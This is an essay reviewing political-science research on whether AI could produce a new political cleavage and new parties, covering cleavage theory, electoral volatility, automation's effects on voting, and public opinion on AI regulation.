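# Could advanced AI create a new political cleavage and new parties?

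## What a political cleavage is and what one about AI would look like

A political cleavage is a lasting division between social groups that shapes whom people identify with and which parties exist. The conflict between workers and employers, for example, gave rise to most of Europe's trade unions and socialist parties. Whether artificial intelligence could create such a division, and whether this would produce new parties or be absorbed by existing ones, is a recent question. AI was not a prominent campaign issue in the 2024 European Parliament elections, according to *New Issue, Old Topics*, a study of party manifestos. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and found that discussion of AI and work rose between 2023 and 2026 but still made up less than one per cent of all speeches. In the United States, Senator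 Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the building of new AI data centres. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), an essay from March, argued that a presidential order on AI regulation had disrupted existing political positions and created a new issue to fight over in the November elections. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy because AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue in rich democracies.

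### Two revolutions and four cleavages

The theory of cleavages starts with *Cleavage Structures, Party Systems, and Voter Alignments* (1967), in which Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western countries to two upheavals. The national revolution, meaning the building of centralised states, set governments against the Church and against provinces with their own language, religion or ethnic identity. The Industrial Revolution set landowners against the new class of industrial entrepreneurs, and workers and tenants against owners and employers.

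The quarrel between state and Church illustrates how a conflict turns into a party. Governments inspired by the French Revolution wanted compulsory schooling under secular control. The Catholic Church had claimed for centuries the right to educate children in the faith. Believers organised first to protest and then as parties of religious defence. Around those parties they built schools, youth movements, trade unions, sports clubs and newspapers. The Dutch call the result *verzuiling*, or pillarisation. A Catholic could read a Catholic paper, join a Catholic union and seldom hear the other side's arguments.

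Many conflicts never produce parties of their own. Farmers everywhere wanted high prices for their produce and cheap manufactured goods, while city people wanted the reverse. In most of Europe, interest groups or existing parties handled this conflict. Separate farmers' parties appeared only where cultural hostility made it bitter, as in the Nordic countries. Conflict between workers and employers, by contrast, produced a working-class party in every European country. A clash of economic interests therefore doesn't guarantee a new party, so AI could destroy jobs without creating one.

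Lipset and Rokkan also described four thresholds that a new movement must cross. The authorities must accept its right to protest (legitimation), its supporters must have the vote (incorporation), it must be able to win seats without joining an older party (representation), and winning an election must give it enough power to bring about change (majority power). A movement about AI in a present-day democracy has already crossed the first two, so its first obstacle is representation, which depends heavily on the electoral system.

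Lipset and Rokkan's best-known claim is that party systems "froze". With few exceptions, the parties of the 1960s still reflected the conflicts of the 1920s. They had survived fascism and a world war, and in many countries they were older than most of their voters. This was partly because the first parties to organise had already signed up most of the available supporters by the time all adults could vote, which left few for latecomers. Lipset and Rokkan admitted that they had no straightforward answer to how the parties kept renewing that support from one generation to the next.

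### Telling a cleavage from an issue

Crulli and Emanuele (2025) point out in *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century* that Lipset and Rokkan never precisely defined "cleavage". Most scholars use the definition from a 1990 book by the political scientists Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair, in which a cleavage has three elements: a social base (a group that people belong to because of their place in society), a shared identity or outlook, and an organisation, such as a party, union or church, that acts for the group.

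*How does the education cleavage stack up against the classic cleavages* (Hooghe and Marks, 2024) describes the Norwegian Labour Party of the 1950s, which was tied to a union federation that covered about half the workforce. The party also had cooperatives, a youth organisation and thirty-nine newspapers. Every party member had to join a union affiliated with the federation, or start one if the workplace had none.

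An issue is much smaller than a cleavage. People can disagree about it without belonging to opposed groups, and it may fade without leaving such groups behind. Most AI politics so far looks like this. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 poll in which more than 70% of likely American voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy, but two people who agree on that may have nothing else in common. Still, a question on which 70% agree can divide a country. When Crulli and Emanuele asked people in seven countries to choose between the workers' side and the employers' side, 74% chose the workers, yet class was one of the strongest cleavages they measured. The division depends on whether at least one side cares about the conflict, sees itself as a group and has a party.

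Cross-cutting issues divide supporters within each party more than they divide the parties from one another. European integration divided the British Conservatives in this way for decades. AI may be cutting across party lines in the United States. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* that AI has bisected the existing political divide, and Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) note in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking there appeared bipartisan. Party leaders tend to avoid cross-cutting issues because they are awkward for them. Such an issue becomes a cleavage only if the people on each side find one another and organise.

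A realignment is a lasting change in which social groups support which parties, and it doesn't require a new party. American graduates have moved toward the Democrats and non-graduates toward the Republicans, and Hooghe and Marks find that education now strongly divides the two parties. That shift is the obvious precedent if AI reshapes politics in the United States.

Crulli and Emanuele add another category, the latent cleavage, in which a group exists and its members identify with it, but no party represents them.

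### The newest candidate: education, migration and Europe

Political scientists have suspected at least one other new cleavage since the freeze. In 1998 the Swiss political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi saw one forming between a new middle class that had gained from the transformation of Western Europe and the people who had lost from it. Kriesi and co-authors later studied six countries and found highly educated people much more willing than unskilled workers to open borders. The winners wanted integration with the outside world, while the losers wanted demarcation, meaning protection from it.

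Hooghe and Marks (2017), in *Cleavage theory meets Europe's crises*, call this the transnational cleavage and trace it to reforms of the early 1990s. These reforms, which included the Maastricht Treaty and the creation of the World Trade Organization, made trade and migration easier and moved authority away from national governments. Mainstream parties of left and right supported them, so voters who disliked the changes had no mainstream party to represent them. The euro crisis and the migration crisis of 2015 followed. The share of Europeans naming immigration among their country's two most important issues rose from 15% in spring 2014 to 28% in spring 2016.

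The old parties barely changed their positions. Between one expert survey and the next, 90% of parties shifted by less than a point on a seven-point scale of support for European integration. Voters changed parties instead, and the combined vote share of social democratic, Christian democratic, conservative and liberal parties fell from 75% in the first national elections after 2000 to 64% by the start of 2017. The gains went mostly to parties at the extremes of the new conflict, which political scientists call GAL (green, alternative and libertarian) and TAN (traditional, authoritarian and nationalist). Green parties are at the GAL end and the radical right is at the TAN end. In countries such as Britain and France, where the rules make it hard for new parties to enter, much of the conflict took place inside the old ones.

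Hooghe and Marks's 2024 paper explains why education can divide voters by comparing the university to the factory. Both bring together large numbers of people in a similar position, who can then discover what they share. Whether people go to university is also settled in their teens and is hard to change later. To show how far this division has gone, they use the Party Cleavage Index, which is a group's share of a party's voters minus its share of society. If workers are 80% of a party's voters and 60% of the population, the index is 20%. Across eight Western European countries in 2020, the index for higher-educated voters was 20.5% in GAL parties and −20.5% in TAN parties, a gap of 41 points, up from about 10 in 1975. For comparison, the index for workers in the German Social Democrats, a classic workers' party, fell from 27.4% in 1957 to 1.9% in 2020.

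A small new party can score high on the index, and so express a cleavage, without winning over most of its group. Suppose a socialist party wins 10% of the vote, workers cast four-fifths of those votes, and workers are half the population. The index is then 30%, which is very high, although only 16% of workers vote for the party.

Scholars disagree about whether all this amounts to a full cleavage, partly because they define the term differently. GAL and TAN parties have no organizations behind them comparable to the old unions and churches. Hooghe and Marks accept this but argue that a cleavage requires only a durable link between a social group and a party. Crulli and Emanuele keep all three elements and test for each one. In spring 2024 they surveyed 10,701 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom about eight conflicts, old and new. For each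 conflict they asked people which side they were on, how important it was, how close they felt to others on their side and which party, if any, was credible in representing it. A conflict passed if most people on at least one side thought it important and identified with that side, and if the expected social group was more common there than in the whole sample. It also had to have one party family that more people chose as credible than said no party was.

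Class passed the test for a cleavage, and so did the cultural conflicts over migration, LGBTQ+ rights and the environment. Crulli and Emanuele treat these cultural conflicts as one GAL/TAN cleavage because their supporters and parties overlapped so much. The conflict between skilled and unskilled workers also passed, though its ties to parties were weak. It did not line up with the cultural cleavage, because unskilled workers, the economic losers of globalisation, tended to name as their champions the radical left and green parties that cosmopolitans also like. Crulli and Emanuele therefore found no single cleavage between the winners and losers of globalisation.

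This test is careful but not very demanding, since only one side has to pass. The survey told people that "many believe" the conflicts exist, which may have nudged them into seeing them. Some conflicts also seem to have a weak social base. Graduates, for example, made up 35.2% of the cosmopolitans, just 3.1 points above their share of the whole sample. Bornschier, Haffert and colleagues (2024), in *Cleavage Formation in the 21st Century*, make a stronger case that social identities now tie people to the new left and the far right, though their evidence comes from a few northern European countries.

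Whether AI could create a cleavage depends a good deal on which definition is used. Under the strict definition, an AI cleavage is decades behind the class cleavage, since workers displaced by AI have no unions or newspapers of their own. Under the narrow one, it would be enough for a party to draw its votes heavily from one kind of worker in election after election.

### Measuring a cleavage at the ballot box

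Surveys of identity are rare and do not go back very far, so scholars have long used election results, which are widely available, to judge how firmly a cleavage holds. The basic measure is total volatility, the net change in parties' support from one election to the next. Casal Bértoa's *Electoral Volatility* gives the formula, which goes back to the Danish political scientist Mogens Pedersen, as half the sum of the changes in every party's vote share, ignoring plus and minus signs. The sum is halved because each point one party gains is a point another has lost, and would otherwise be counted twice.

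Total volatility cannot separate people switching between two similar parties from people crossing a deep divide. Bartolini and Mair therefore did the same sum over blocs of parties. Federer-Shtayer (2012), in *Alignment, realignment and dealignment in multi-party systems*, sets out both formulas. Take four parties, two on each side of a left–right divide, and two possible results for the next election:

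| | Last election | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (left) | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| B (left) | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| C (right) | 35 | 30 | 38 |
| D (right) | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Total volatility | | 15 | 10 |
| Bloc volatility | | 0 | 10 |

In Result 1 the changes are 10, 10, 5 and 5, which add up to 30, so total volatility is half that, 15. The left stays at 50, so bloc volatility is zero. In Result 2 the changes are 5, 5, 3 and 7, so total volatility is only 10, but the left drops from 50 to 40, so bloc volatility is also 10. Result 2 has the lower total volatility, yet it is the only one in which voters on balance moved between blocs. Dividing bloc volatility by total volatility gives the share of the change that was between blocs, which is 0% in Result 1 and 100% in Result 2.

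Low bloc volatility over many elections marks a strong cleavage, since voters may switch parties but stay on their own side. Emanuele, Marino and Angelucci (2020), in *The congealing of a new cleavage*, tracked the parties of demarcation through European Parliament elections from 1979 to 2019. They found that the cleavage had emerged in most EU countries and peaked in 2019, but they judged that it had not yet reached maturity.

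These figures have two limitations. First, they are net, so if 5% of voters go from left to right and another 5% go the other way, the movements cancel out. Second, researchers have to sort the parties into blocs, which was fairly easy for class but is guesswork for AI. Chueri and Törnberg find green parties evenly split between regulating AI at work and promoting it, and social democrats leaning towards promotion, so two reasonable researchers could divide the parties differently and get different answers from the same election.

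### Where AI might divide people

The most obvious divide would be over jobs and income. A report that Senator Sanders released in October 2025 warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Political economists expected parties to argue about compensating the people who lose out, through unemployment benefits, shorter hours or a basic income, but parties hardly do. Chueri and Törnberg counted how often members of parliament mentioned different responses to AI at work, and found that 55.2% of mentions were of investment and adoption, 21.8% of regulation and restriction, 20.6% of training and 2.3% of compensation. The divide over jobs also includes employers' power. Workers whom an algorithm monitors, or whose judgement a model replaces, lose power at work long before they lose a job, and green and left members of parliament in Europe have pressed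 for rights to information, explanation and human oversight.

Who owns the gains from AI is a separate issue from employment, because a country could keep everyone employed while most of the new wealth went to the owners of models and chips. This division is the closest to the old cleavage between workers and employers, so it is the one existing left parties can most easily claim.

Another conflict is over whether the state should speed AI up or hold it back. Chueri and Törnberg see this enablement–regulation axis as the main conflict between parties. The radical left most clearly favors restriction, while the mainstream right favors enablement. The radical right also favors enablement, which is odd because workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it.

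Some people want AI development to slow down because they fear it could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, but this fear divides people differently than jobs and economic gains do. A catastrophe would hit everyone, so the split is between people who believe in the danger and people who doubt it, and neither group has an obvious place in the social structure. Lipset and Rokkan distinguished conflicts over who gets what, which bargaining can settle, from conflicts over moral right and human destiny, which demand total commitment and leave little room for compromise. Conflicts over jobs and gains are closer to the first kind, while conflict over extinction is closer to the second.

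Data centres divide people by where they live. Those next door to one have a grievance that people two hundred miles away may not share, even if both groups use AI every day. Lipset and Rokkan would have put this conflict on their territorial axis, alongside provincial resistance to a distant capital.

These lines do not obviously coincide. An engineer with shares in an AI company may worry about extinction, and a town that fights a data centre may be happy with the chatbots it serves. Cleavages form when parties combine such separate issues. Hooghe and Marks found that positions on Europe and on immigration were strongly correlated among green and radical right parties (0.82) but only weakly among mainstream parties (0.33). An AI cleavage would need someone to combine jobs, gains, pace and data centres in the same way. In *AI in party competition*, Koenig (2025) examines whether competition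 over AI fits the existing lines of conflict or departs from them. On work, at least, it mostly fits, with the left critical of AI and the right welcoming it. The clearest exception is the exposed workers who vote for the radical right.

### The argument in four steps

AI would produce a cleavage with its own parties only if it created groups with opposed interests, people in those groups came to see themselves as groups, the existing parties failed to represent them, and electoral rules let a new party in.

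Hooghe and Marks argue that today's parties take shape alongside a new division, whereas the socialist parties could build on groups that had existed for decades. A party might therefore create some of the group feeling it needs to win votes, rather than depend on all of it existing beforehand.

The chain can also break at any point, and the politics that follows depends on where. If there are no opposed groups, or people don't think of themselves as belonging to one, AI remains an issue, perhaps a prominent one, but doesn't become a cleavage. If an existing party takes up the losers' cause, voters realign among the existing parties. If no party does and electoral rules keep new parties out, the conflict moves inside the existing ones. This happened to the British Conservatives over Europe. In 2014, two years before Britain voted to leave the EU, experts rated the party's internal division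 on the question at 7.3 out of 10.

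## Who gains and loses from AI, and whether the losers form a group

An AI cleavage would need a group of people whom AI harms or helps in the same way, and industrial workers are the usual standard for comparison. A coal mine or steelworks put thousands of people under one employer, on the same shifts and at similar wages. They lived in the same streets and drank in the same clubs, so grievances against the company soon became common knowledge. Unions organised these workers, and miners could stop coal production by striking. In the winter of 1973–74 British miners refused overtime and then went on strike. During the dispute the government put most of industry on a three-day week to save electricity, called an election and lost office.

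Even when many people lose from the same thing, they can form a group only if they can find one another, and it helps a great deal if someone needs their work. Automation directly reduces that need, which weakens strikes, because a strike hurts an employer only if the employer can't replace the strikers.

### What robots did to votes

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure to robots, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a delivery van would seem unexposed. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which occupation each person would probably have had in the labour market before robots arrived. They combined that estimate with a score for how easily machines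 could do the work and with the pace at which the country was adopting robots that year.

According to Bocconi, the Milan university where the three researchers are professors, someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone at the 25th. That is a large difference, since average support for these parties in the sample was only around 5%. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy. The link to the radical right remained after controlling for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. But it is still a correlation, and the exposure score is partly based on skill level and demographic traits, which also affect votes for other reasons.

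In eleven West European countries in the 2010s, the probability of voting for the radical right rose by 3.9 percentage points, and that of voting for the mainstream right fell by 16, as the automation risk of a person's occupation went from 0 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the mainstream right's loss must therefore have gone to abstention or the left, although neither the mainstream nor the radical left gained by a statistically significant amount. The move to the radical right was clearest among people who said they were "coping" on their present income, and so still had something to lose. Those who already found it very difficult to get by tended not to vote at all. The risk measure is crude because it assigns the same risk to everyone in a broad occupational group, whatever work each person does.

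Other European survey data, from 23 countries between 2002 and 2018, also suggest that exposure makes people less politically engaged. More exposed people were about six percentage points less likely to vote in national elections and seven points less likely to feel close to any party, which would make it harder to build a party around them.

The voters who did move didn't found a party for people who had lost out to automation, and many went to parties whose main subject was immigration. Gallego and Kurer, in *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*, suggest that voters may not see how much of their trouble comes from technology and so blame something else. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the decline of labour unions probably helps to explain why the reaction went to the right, though this was a suspicion that the team was still collecting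 data to test. It would make sense, because unions used to offer workers in this position an explanation, a remedy and companionship.

Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled twenty waves of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote not only for right-wing populists but also for the mainstream left. Differences in government compensation had limited effects. Where spending and labour regulation did matter, they were associated with more voting for both camps among the affected workers. These results give little support to the suggestion by Brookings, an American think tank, that a strong welfare state may soften the political effects of automation.

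### Generative AI and office workers

All of this evidence concerns industrial robots or routine work. Generative AI, which writes text and code, reaches educated office workers, whom robots did not affect. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six rounds up to March 2026. In the first round, nearly half of those with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with roughly a fifth of those with a high school diploma or some college.

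On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%, with users at 25% and non-users at 18%. Estimates were about 3.2 points higher for every extra ten hours of use a week, even among people in the same broad occupation. Workers who used AI for programming or mathematics tended to be more afraid than those who used it for writing. Estimates varied widely, with 40% of users and 53% of non-users putting their risk below 5%.

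The people most afraid of AI are often those who get the most out of it, so a programmer may gain from it this year and expect to lose from it in two years. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 24% of workers in Britain expected to lose personally from AI and 10% expected to gain. Experts' ratings of which occupations AI threatens only partly predicted who expected to lose or gain, because education, gender, age and sector also mattered. This makes it harder to organise AI's losers by occupation, since many of them are outside the occupations that experts consider threatened.

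The usual theory is that a new technology makes people feel at risk, so they demand insurance from government, such as better unemployment benefits. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), in *Rage against the machine?*, tested this in July 2023 on 1,041 British adults. A random half used ChatGPT for three office tasks, which were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The other half worked without it. The ChatGPT group felt no more at risk of losing their jobs than the others, but they were more supportive of policies that help people into work, such as retraining. Haslberger and colleagues think that participants were worried about other people. The study has a serious limit, because everyone in the sample already had a ChatGPT account, which in mid-2023 made them early adopters. The researchers also caution,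 in the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), that people may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely.

Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego, in *Unpacking Technological Risks*, asked workers in Spain about different kinds of worry about technology. Fear of losing one's job to a machine was modestly associated with support for some redistribution. Technostress (strain from having to cope with new technology) and general unease about technology at work were associated with support for slowing the technology down, but not with support for redistribution. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, showed people news about technology's effects on either routine or white-collar jobs. They expected readers to want more regulation, especially when the news concerned their own kind of work.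 The news had only a modest effect on average, but people who knew a lot about technology responded strongly and as expected.

These studies disagree about perceived risk, but they suggest that anxiety about AI at work is at least as likely to make people want AI regulated or slowed as to make them want financial support. People also seem to learn about AI before they get angry about it. The most responsive people were the heavy users in Hartley's study and the technology-minded readers in Heinrich and Witko's, and they are a minority.

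Evidence on actual votes is thinner and mixed. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* uses survey data from 26 European countries and measures each occupation's exposure by how far its tasks overlap with the capabilities described in patents. It finds higher support for the radical right in more exposed occupations, much as with robots. In the United States, *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse. It used millions of job advertisements to measure growth in demand for AI skills in each county, then compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential votes. An increase of one standard deviation, about a tenth of a percentage point in the share of vacancies that ask for AI skills, was associated with a Democratic vote share 3.4 points higher. The difference was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 in Democratic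 strongholds.

The researchers suggest that moderates rewarded the president's party for a healthy local economy, and that AI jobs attracted educated workers who already leaned left. But a shift of 34 voters in a thousand is very large for one extra AI vacancy in a thousand. The study controls for robots, import competition, Covid and local social conditions, but part of the shift probably reflects that counties with more AI vacancies were doing well for other reasons. Because the incumbent was a Democrat, the study also can't separate a gain for the left from a gain for the party in power. And it measures places where AI created demand for workers, so it can't show how people vote after AI takes their jobs, which is the case that matters most for a new cleavage.

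### Missing hires

Very few people seem to have lost work to AI so far. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks in November, the lowest on record. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

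Young workers are the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use payroll records for millions of Americans through June 2026. They too find no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap has widened steadily since the team first reported it in August 2025, mainly because of reduced hiring rather than job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly call their findings descriptive. The gap shrinks after they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data.

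*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate from two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They estimate that the American economy has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if it had followed its 2005–2019 trend, a shortfall of 4% to 5%. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of this.

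Politically, a job that was never created is very different from one that someone lost. When a plant closes, the workers know when they lost their jobs and who else did. A 23-year-old whose fortieth application gets no answer can't tell whether the reason was AI, interest rates or a better candidate, and can't identify others in the same position. Even if AI accounts for the whole 1.5 million, most of the people affected have no way of knowing that AI was the reason.

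### If exposure stays thin

AI may continue to change a little of almost everyone's work, roughly as it does now. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* calls its current use "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Lichtenberg, says the core of such work shrinks while the checking and supervision around it grow.

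The opposed groups would be people whom AI makes more productive and people whom it makes easier to monitor or replace. Both could be large, and the British figures of 24% and 10% give some idea of their size. But the two groups would work in the same offices, and many people would belong to both. An accountant might enjoy faster spreadsheets but hate the software that counts her keystrokes. People who lose from AI would therefore have no reason to come together as a group.

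Workers would keep their leverage in this case because employers would still need them, and that favours the organisations workers already have. A union can bargain over monitoring software as it does over shifts, without a new party. AI would then be another issue in the old conflict between workers and employers.

### If a few professions take the losses

The damage could also fall on particular kinds of work. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that found weak employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. According to the analysis, companies had attributed 208,000 job cuts to AI since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026. By comparison, American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone.

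When AI displaces workers, the opposed groups are much easier to name, such as illustrators and the firms that stopped commissioning them, or junior programmers and the companies that closed their graduate schemes. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers over the whole transition. McKinsey projects that 6 to 16 million may have to change occupation by 2035. But displaced workers alone would be a small share of voters. Roughly 60% of American adults have jobs, so 9% of workers is about 5% of adults. If a third of them voted for a party of the displaced, that would be less than 2% of adults. To get much further, the party would also need votes from their families and from people who fear losing their jobs next.

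The group would also shrink over time. McKinsey's midpoint of 11 million changes of occupation by 2035 comes to about 100,000 a month, while employers made 5.4 million hires in September. Most displaced designers would presumably find other work, and a designer who retrained as a nurse would have a nurse's workplace and union. The welder who now drives a delivery van made the same kind of move. A recession could change this by concentrating the losses in a few months, because thousands of people from one profession who lose their jobs at the same time are more likely to notice one another. Goldman found that automation does little damage in a healthy economy and speeds up in downturns. Routine jobs declined in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered.

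Whether workers who lose from AI organise depends on their profession. Hollywood's screenwriters, who have a strong union and few employers, struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI. Freelance illustrators mostly work alone and compete with one another for commissions. Call-centre staff share a workplace, but many don't stay long enough to organise.

The screenwriters also struck while the studios still needed them. Workers lose leverage as they are displaced, so a profession has to act while job losses are still mostly a fear. The pattern of missing hires makes that harder, because the experienced workers who could strike have mostly kept their jobs, and the young people who have lost out were never hired.

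### If AI does most of the work

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Even at 20%, four-fifths of the labour force would still have jobs. Automation of most jobs would be a far larger change, and there is no sign of it yet in the employment figures.

If AI eliminated most jobs, it would create the simplest division, between the people who own the AI systems and almost everyone else. The losers would be a majority of adults, but a majority can still be one side of a cleavage. Most people side with workers against employers, and class still divides voters. The line between winners and losers would be blurred, though. Anyone whose pension fund holds technology shares would own a small part of the winning companies, and people who kept their jobs, perhaps in nursing or the police, might care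 more about protecting what they have than about demanding change.

The bigger difficulty is that this majority would have lost the workplace, where industrial workers met, and with it the ability to strike. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues for full employment rather than cash compensation, partly because, as Irwin and Brown quote him, "Tighter job markets give workers options." By the same reasoning, mass automation would weaken even workers who still had jobs, because so many others would want those jobs.

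People who lose their jobs to AI could no longer strike, but they could still vote. Pensioners can't strike either, yet governments take care not to offend them because they turn out in large numbers and depend on a state payment that politicians can cut. A population living on public income would have the same kind of common interest, and a much larger one. Its demands would be about the size of that income and who pays for it, which are familiar issues for existing left parties. It is unclear whether people without jobs would keep voting, and the European evidence on robots isn't encouraging, since the people under the most pressure tended to abstain.

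### Scattered losers, then and now

One objection to the idea of an AI cleavage is that the people who lose from AI are too scattered and too unequal to form its social base. A programmer with savings and a call-centre worker behind on the rent live in different neighbourhoods and have different incomes. If both lost their jobs, they might not agree that the same thing had happened to them.

The votes of people who lost from globalisation helped to remake European party systems, but those people were less scattered than defenders of the idea suggest. Colantone notes that import competition ruined entire industrial districts, so people who lost from trade often lived in the same town. Firms that adopt robots, by contrast, tend to be successful. The losers from robots are the better comparison for AI because they lived among the winners, and Anelli and colleagues found that comparisons between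 regions masked distress that showed up clearly between individuals. These voters changed their votes too, so being scattered evidently doesn't prevent that.

People who lose out from AI may not get a party of their own. Those who lost out to robots voted for parties that offered a shared identity based on nation and hostility to immigration, which has nothing to do with robots. AI's losers could vote for these parties too, but the radical right isn't courting them over AI, since Chueri and Törnberg find that its members of parliament favor adopting the technology.

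The losers' unequal incomes matter most if they want money. Green and colleagues found that people who expected to lose from AI and people who expected to gain were about equally keen on redistribution, so fear of AI is a poor guide to where someone stands in the old economic conflict. The two groups did differ on immigration and on spending on education and training. Programmers and call-centre workers could both want to slow the technology down, and the Spanish survey suggests that worried workers tend to want this.

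Recent graduates come closest to being a group already. They are about the same age, many spent years on the same campuses, and if the payroll data are right, they are the people employers have stopped hiring. Hooghe and Marks compare the university to the factory as a place where a group forms, but graduates leave it just before they find out that there is no job. Many already have parties to vote for, on the green and libertarian left.

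## What the public thinks about AI and how much it matters to votes

People who lose out to the same technology need a shared outlook before they can form one side of a cleavage. Opinion polls can help show whether they have one, but polls tend to mix up three things: direction (whether someone is for or against AI), salience (how much weight they give it when they vote), and identity (whether they see themselves as belonging to a side). Britain's dispute over Europe shows how much these can differ. Around 2010 plenty of Britons disliked the EU, but few named it among the country's most important issues. A few years after the 2016 referendum, millions thought of themselves as Leavers or Remainers, and many felt more attached to that label than to a party. On AI, pollsters have often measured direction and occasionally salience, but rarely identity.

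### Worried almost everywhere

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that more people were concerned than excited about the use of AI across the 25 countries it covers. American voters surveyed for the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* chose among four descriptions of AI, and 36% picked "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". Two-thirds of the Americans, Germans and Italians whom Battiston and colleagues surveyed in late 2024 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

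Opinions of AI vary by country. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a poll of nearly 14,000 people by the firm Mandate, in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Social Europe calls this divide geographical rather than ideological. A gap between countries can't become a political cleavage, because their citizens vote in separate elections.

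For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, Britain and the United States. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulation, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, roughly four times the difference that either of the other two features made.

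Support for regulating AI rose with age, education and income, but did not vary with left–right ideology, trust in government or occupation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more in favour, but so were people who knew more about it. Support for regulation is therefore a poor sign that someone is against AI.

Politics played a larger role in an earlier German survey. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. They built a Bayesian network, which maps how answers help to predict one another. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people intended to vote for the left or the right, and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. People who saw AI mainly as a risk also held more ideological sets of beliefs than people who saw it as an opportunity.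 But the researchers fixed political orientation as a starting point of the network, so it could show party preference shaping views of AI but not views of AI shaping party preference, which a new cleavage would require.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey is larger and more recent, and it includes 2,010 Germans. But its result on ideology pools seven countries. If the left wanted more regulation in one country and the right wanted more in another, the two patterns would cancel out.

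### Differences within one country

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. The table shows the percentage of each group who chose one of the top two of five answers on AI's risks and benefits for society, and the percentage who at least somewhat agreed with federal funding for AI research.

| Group | High risk | High benefit | Supports federal funding |
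|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 49 | 27 | 54 |
| Independents | 50 | 20 | 39 |
| Republicans | 47 | 29 | 45 |
| Men | 45 | 30 | 54 |
| Women | 51 | 22 | 40 |
| Aged 18–25 | 57 | 24 | 37 |
| Aged 65 and over | 44 | 20 | 47 |
| High school or less | 48 | 21 | 35 |
| Four-year degree or more | 48 | 28 | 55 |

Party and education make almost no difference to how risky people think AI is. But support for federal funding is 20 points higher among graduates than among people who never went to college, a bigger gap than those between the parties or between men and women. The existing education divide between American parties therefore appears in people's enthusiasm for AI but not in their fear of it. Independents are less likely than Democrats or Republicans to see large benefits or to support funding. That would be useful to a new party, although people who avoid parties are also hard to recruit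 into one.

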